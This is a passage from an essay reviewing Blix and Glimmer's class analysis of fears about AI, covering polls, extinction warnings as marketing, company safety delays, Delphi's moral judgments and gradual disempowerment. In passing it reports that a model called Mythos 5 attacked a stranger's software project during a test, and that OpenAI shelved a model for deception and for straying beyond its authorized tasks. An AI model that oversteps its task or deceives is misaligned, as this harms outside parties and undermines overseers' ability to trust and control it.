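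Business leaders now make the comparison too. *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He says an authorized person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task.

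One could read this as an admission that bosses see AI as an employee. In a review for *Critical Inquiry* that the publisher quotes, Matthew Kirschenbaum says that Blix and Glimmer may be the first to posit "a real structural homology" between AI and the capitalist systems around it. In biology, homologous parts share an origin, like a bat's wing and a human arm, whereas a bat's wing and a butterfly's wing look alike only because both animals have to fly. The fear of disobedient AI could be inherited from the fear of disobedient workers, or it could resemble that fear because it responds to a similar problem.

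The safer explanation is that owners face a similar problem with AI and with staff, because they delegate tasks to both. Anyone who delegates a task faces this problem, including patients with surgeons, voters with politicians, and a workers' cooperative that buys a robot. Showing that owners have displaced a fear of their staff onto machines would take further evidence, such as a finding that owners who have lived through a bitter strike fear AI more than other owners do.

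The Mythos 5 incident is also more like the robot and the vase than like Čapek's play. The model attacked a stranger's software project while pursuing the task its testers had set, whereas workers in revolt stop doing what their employer asked.

### Who is afraid

Villarreal finds the explanation based on professionals' anxiety "a bit too neat." He says ideas about runaway AI took shape almost 20 years ago among socially isolated teenagers interested in science, who met on forums such as LessWrong, rather than among ambitious people in Silicon Valley.

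Any account based on jobs can't easily explain the teenagers, who had no jobs to lose. Blix and Glimmer could answer that a lonely teenager who is good at mathematics may value intelligence even more than a manager does. They could also say that the ideas spread later among professionals for reasons of class, but then the class reading would explain the audience for the ideas and not the ideas themselves.

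Surveys can partly test whether fear of AI comes mainly from a threat to status. If it does, people with good salaries and degrees should be the most worried, but they are the least worried about their own jobs. Semafor's *AI exacerbates class divide, progressive poll shows* reports a poll by Ipsos and the liberal group Groundwork Collaborative in which four in ten workers earning $100,000 or more expected AI to make their jobs better, compared with 19 percent of those earning under $50,000. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports a similar gap by education. Nearly half of workers with a college degree expected an improvement, compared with about one in five of those with a high school education or less. The NationofChange headline goes too far, because workers who do not expect an improvement may expect no change.

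Answers in that poll differed by race as well as class. Twelve percent of Black workers expected AI to replace their job, compared with 4 percent of white workers. Another Goodreads reader criticizes Blix and Glimmer for leaving race out of their analysis.

Two larger polls confirm that people on low wages are worried. Gold, in *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs*, reports a late 2025 poll of 3,048 lower-wage American workers. It found that 52 percent felt negative about AI and 70 percent would stop companies from developing technology that could eliminate many jobs. The New Republic reports a poll of 2,511 working-class voters, whom the pollsters identified by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings. It found that 73 percent were concerned about job losses in the country and 62 percent about job losses in their own household or among people close to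 them. Both polls covered only the less well-off, so they cannot show whether richer people worry less.

These results support Blix and Glimmer's broad claim that class changes how people relate to technology, but not the narrower claim that professionals are the most frightened. However, someone can look forward to using AI at work and still fear that it will kill everyone.

Fewer pollsters have asked about extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction. Six percent named AI as one of their two top issues, and about 2 percent did both. Many people apparently think extinction is likely without treating AI as a top issue, which complicates a theory about why the idea of extinction resonates.

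YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* comes closest to a comparison by occupation, although the question was about technology in general. Among Americans who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41 percent of all Americans. Despite these similar figures, each class could still have its own reasons for concern, and a pollster would have to ask about those reasons to find out. The gap between parties was larger, with 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans concerned.

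## Extinction warnings as marketing, distraction and a claim to speak for humanity

A chief executive who tells the public that his product might end the world is also telling them that it is powerful. Blix and Glimmer point out that the audience for Sam Altman's "lights out" remark presumably included potential investors. They think frightening talk makes artificial general intelligence seem close and leads people to think that someone could harness its power for profit. The pitch is even simpler for arms makers, because their customers want something destructive. Eric Schmidt has backed several AI companies that sell drones, surveillance or targeting systems.

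The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are well-known defenders of this hype critique, which holds that claims about AI's power, including its dangers, are mainly exaggerations that help to sell it. Blix told Convergence he had "absolutely no doubt" that they were right about a lot of it, but he saw a danger in overstating the point.

In their essay on hype, Blix and Glimmer say that calling something hype is a technical claim that a tool cannot do what its seller promises. They think hardly any of the problems with AI would go away if all the exaggeration stopped. In their critique, investors and corporate customers hear the sales pitch as an advertisement, while workers hear it as a threat that a machine could replace them. That threat can hold down wages even if the machine would do the job badly.

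One of their examples is a State Department program called "Catch and Revoke," which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with American foreign policy. Such a program will make mistakes. Blix told Convergence that it might mistake a post about Ukraine for one about Palestine, or flag a supporter of the president. Blix and Glimmer attribute two aims to the government, more deportations and less speech of a certain kind, and think mistakes help with both, whereas a critic of hype would call them failures. A wrongly canceled visa still leads to a deportation. Vagueness helps to silence people, as the book also argues, because anyone who knows exactly which words a censor forbids can write around them.

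This reasoning only works if the screening is accurate enough to make silence worthwhile and vague enough that nobody knows how much silence is enough. If the software flagged people at random, keeping quiet would protect nobody. Blix seems to see this, since he describes the technology as working "just good enough for doing bad things." The essay doesn't give a figure for how many students went quiet. It does cite the arrest of Mahmoud Khalil. Immigration agents came for him over a student visa and took him anyway when they learned that he was a permanent resident. The arrest suggests that the officials didn't mind mistakes, but Blix and Glimmer do not claim that software picked him out.

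If Blix and Glimmer are right about the visas, an AI system can be overrated and still do harm. Similarly, extinction warnings could help companies market AI and still be true.

### What the companies gave up

One test of the marketing explanation is whether companies act on their warnings when doing so costs them money, since a company that only wanted to sound dangerous would issue warnings and keep selling. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

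That is an odd way to advertise. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so a company with no fear of extinction might have held it back too. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The episode is decent evidence that alignment problems are real and can cost companies money, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI's leaders fear.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a different sacrifice in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though smaller-scale research continues.

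In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic may lose much more by starting six weeks late in a race with OpenAI and Google than the world gains from the delay, so a skeptic couldn't use the forecast alone to show that the company sacrificed little. The delay may also benefit Anthropic, since a reputation for caution appeals to some customers and employees. Blix and Glimmer could point to how short the delay is. If competitors punish any firm that stops for long, a few weeks may be about as long as a worried company can wait.

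Amodei also wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture," a term for an industry shaping the rules that are supposed to restrain it, usually to protect established firms from newcomers.

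The charge has some force, because a law that binds everyone lets the leading companies slow down without losing their lead, and a large company can afford auditors more easily than a small one. A delay that binds only Anthropic is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a call for a law. But a company can sincerely fear a technology and also prefer rules that suit it, so the details of the proposal are probably more useful to examine than Amodei's motives. The waiting period, for instance, would mainly affect the leaders, because only a lab with a much stronger model has anything to wait for.

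### Extinction and present harms

Blix and Glimmer argue that frightening talk also helps the industry because, if the survival of humanity is at stake, worries about data centers' energy use, artists' incomes, discrimination or mass surveillance are "easily brushed aside." Blix told Convergence that if owners such as Schmidt and Elon Musk get to explain what the nightmares are about, the rest of us "might end up fighting windmills." In a 2023 editorial, the journal *Nature* similarly urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday and deal with the risks AI poses today.

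In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asked in reply why we shouldn't care about both. That is a fair question about what people ought to do, but the distraction complaint is about what they actually do when their attention is limited, and assessing it requires evidence.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in *PNAS*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human survival. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control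 group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read.

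One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few striking results by chance. After correction for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The title of their paper is a little stronger than the evidence, which shows no consistent effect but can't rule out a small one.

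Five headlines are also much less exposure than years of news coverage. A bigger limitation is that people who rate two dangers on separate scales don't have to choose between them. A foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both, and a legislature has only so many days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people humanize AI, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the simple claim that extinction warnings distract individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

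To measure the effect of the warnings, somebody would have to follow grants, hearings and bills over several years and estimate how they would have looked without the warnings, which is difficult because ChatGPT arrived just before the most prominent ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises this problem for the claim that talk of extinction drew investment into AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more such systems then made people worry about extinction. The paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves may distract from present harms, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

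### Who "we" are

The people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction called, on everyone's behalf, for reducing the risk from AI to be a global priority. Blix and Glimmer ask who belongs to the "vague and elusive" group that AI supposedly threatens, and who is "merely an afterthought." "Humanity" accurately describes the victims, since extinction would spare nobody. The word is more doubtful as a claim to authority, because nobody elected the people who decide how much risk to run or what to sacrifice to reduce it.

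Blix and Glimmer illustrate this with the fraud at FTX. Caroline Ellison, a former executive, took part in it with Sam Bankman-Fried, and a former colleague said she wanted to make money to stop AI from causing extinction. Blix and Glimmer add that the pair planned to save humanity from AI by building more of it, through an investment in Anthropic. Nobody consulted FTX's depositors, who were also part of humanity. Still, someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and also believe that stealing is wrong, so the crimes of two people are very weak evidence about the danger they cited.

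The story is easy to read as an attack on longtermism, although Blix and Glimmer do not name it there. Bankman-Fried's wish for unlimited money makes most sense if the stakes are close to infinite, as they can be under longtermism. But whether someone needs longtermism to justify worrying about AI depends on how likely and how near they think the danger is.

About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance that AI kills all of them within 30 years amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without counting anyone unborn. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight, and few people would make it a global priority. Also counting ten thousand trillion future people would raise the expected loss from that tiny chance to ten million lives. The argument for prioritizing extinction risk therefore depends on longtermism when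 the risk is very small or very distant. Longtermism adds little when someone expects a substantial risk within decades, so a critic of that person has to dispute the probability.

Some powerful people do not claim to be on humanity's side. Garrison Lovely's Jacobin article *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) opens with Google co-founder Larry Page, who has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist." It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that "we should not resist succession." Blix told Convergence that some owners think of AI as a successor species, though he believes most of them do not want everyone to die.

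### Whose values

An aligned AI does what its makers or users intend, which other people may not want. Blix had worked on a version of this problem before the book. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a program that outputs moral judgments on situations described in a few words. It labeled killing a bear "it's wrong," killing a bear to save your child "it's okay," and killing a bear to please your child "it's bad."

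In *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), Talat, Blix and colleagues argued that the whole enterprise was misconceived. Delphi's makers said they were only describing what people think. Talat and colleagues replied that a program that issues verdicts on new cases also sets a standard for what people ought to do. Delphi derives that standard from the judgments of paid online workers, often about stories from Reddit. The workers whose demographics had been recorded were overwhelmingly white and American.

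Talat and colleagues compare this with a famous contest in which a crowd guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess came very close, but the ox had a true weight to guess. On moral questions the average often just reflects the majority, and in parts of Europe the majority is prejudiced against Roma. Moral views change, they argue, because people can dissent from them, as opponents of slavery did. A program like Delphi appeals to the majority without letting anyone answer back, which they call "populism without democracy." Nobody is responsible for its verdicts either, since the workers have no control over how the program uses their answers. The revised version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022), called any such system "unsafe at any accuracy." The later argument about visa screening is similar, in that a more accurate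 program would not solve the problem.

Delphi's makers have since accepted part of the criticism. In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe the workers as primarily educated, white and American. They report that Delphi agreed with the workers' judgments 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for the general-purpose model GPT-4. They also asked Delphi about 38 human rights for each of 213 groups. It failed to affirm the right in 1.3 percent of cases, and did worst on poor and homeless people and people from places such as North Korea and the Middle East. Extra training on questions that Delphi had got wrong in public reduced the figure to 0.7 percent. Another version combines Delphi's verdicts with ten explicit moral rules, to prevent mistakes on questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it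 creates jobs.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's everyday decisions, and that society at large should debate whether a successor ever will be. Reducing bias does not answer the objection that people cannot contest the verdicts. The version with explicit rules partly answers it, because a user can trace which rule affected a verdict and change that rule, although somebody still has to choose the rules.

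Talat and colleagues would rather make machines safe the way seat belts make cars safe, without giving the machines any ethics. That approach suits a tool that a person operates directly better than an agent that works alone for hours, as the attack by Mythos 5 on a stranger's software project suggests. But the testers could have prevented that attack by cutting off internet access, a safeguard that doesn't require the machine to have ethics.

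Whose values an AI serves probably matters less for the risk of extinction than for most other things the AI might do, because almost every moral view forbids killing everyone. It matters a great deal if the danger is that only a few people, or nobody, will end up in control.

### Losing control without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe an existential risk that does not require AI to rebel. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to pay for labor, and that pay lets people buy what they want. If AI can do nearly all the work for less, that dependence ends. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has as little reason to listen to its citizens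 as one funded by oil, and automated police will carry out orders that human officers might have refused.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because a firm that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that insists on it falls behind its rivals. A government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. At worst, people might be unable to afford land, energy or other necessities even during an economic boom. Solving the alignment problem for each AI would not be enough, because every system could do what its designers intended while people lost their influence over society as a whole.

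Blix and Glimmer would recognize the mechanism. Their oil executive also has to do what any replacement would do, and neither account depends on an AI having goals of its own. They would probably object to Kulveit and colleagues describing today's institutions as "fairly aligned" with human preferences, even though Kulveit and colleagues add that they do not mean these institutions are just. Blix and Glimmer think capitalism already works against most people, and that talk of "human" influence hides who has it. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that warehouse workers can still strike, because Amazon still needs somebody in the warehouse. They also think AI systems may become too fast and complex for anyone to oversee, in which case the owners would lose control as well.

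The arguments also rest on different forecasts. In the essay on hype, Blix and Glimmer repeat the comparison with fast fashion and say that the obvious prospect is cheap work of lower quality, not full automation. Gradual disempowerment requires machines that outcompete people at almost everything. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "lower quality" poorly describes what the best systems can do in mathematics, but we can't infer from that how soon machines will replace nurses or plumbers.

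Lovely, who shares Blix and Glimmer's side of politics, has similar worries. In Jacobin he describes an obedient artificial general intelligence as the worker capitalists dream of, one that needs no wages or bathroom breaks and will never unionize. Companies therefore have a reason to build it even though their own leaders say it might kill everyone. He doubts that anyone could simply unplug it, because a model powerful enough to be a threat would probably be the most valuable thing in existence. He thinks the dispute between people who fear extinction and people who fear present harms hides a more important one, between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more human.

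Lovely sums this up as capitalism against humanity. That is too simple, since the Soviet Union had no shareholders and still built nuclear and biological weapons. He has conceded that socialist governments would also feel pressure to build such machines. But he thinks companies pursue them harder, because a government that automates people's jobs has to worry about losing their support.

Blix and Glimmer could accept most of Lovely's account of why companies build AI. But they call AI "a weapon in the hands of the powerful," while Lovely thinks the powerful may lose control of it. He says that socialists who refuse to consider what future systems could do are giving up their say in decisions about AI. All three would welcome a union contract that limits automation. A law requiring companies to test models for deception before release would probably matter much more to Lovely, because Blix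 and Glimmer do not believe that today's models can scheme.
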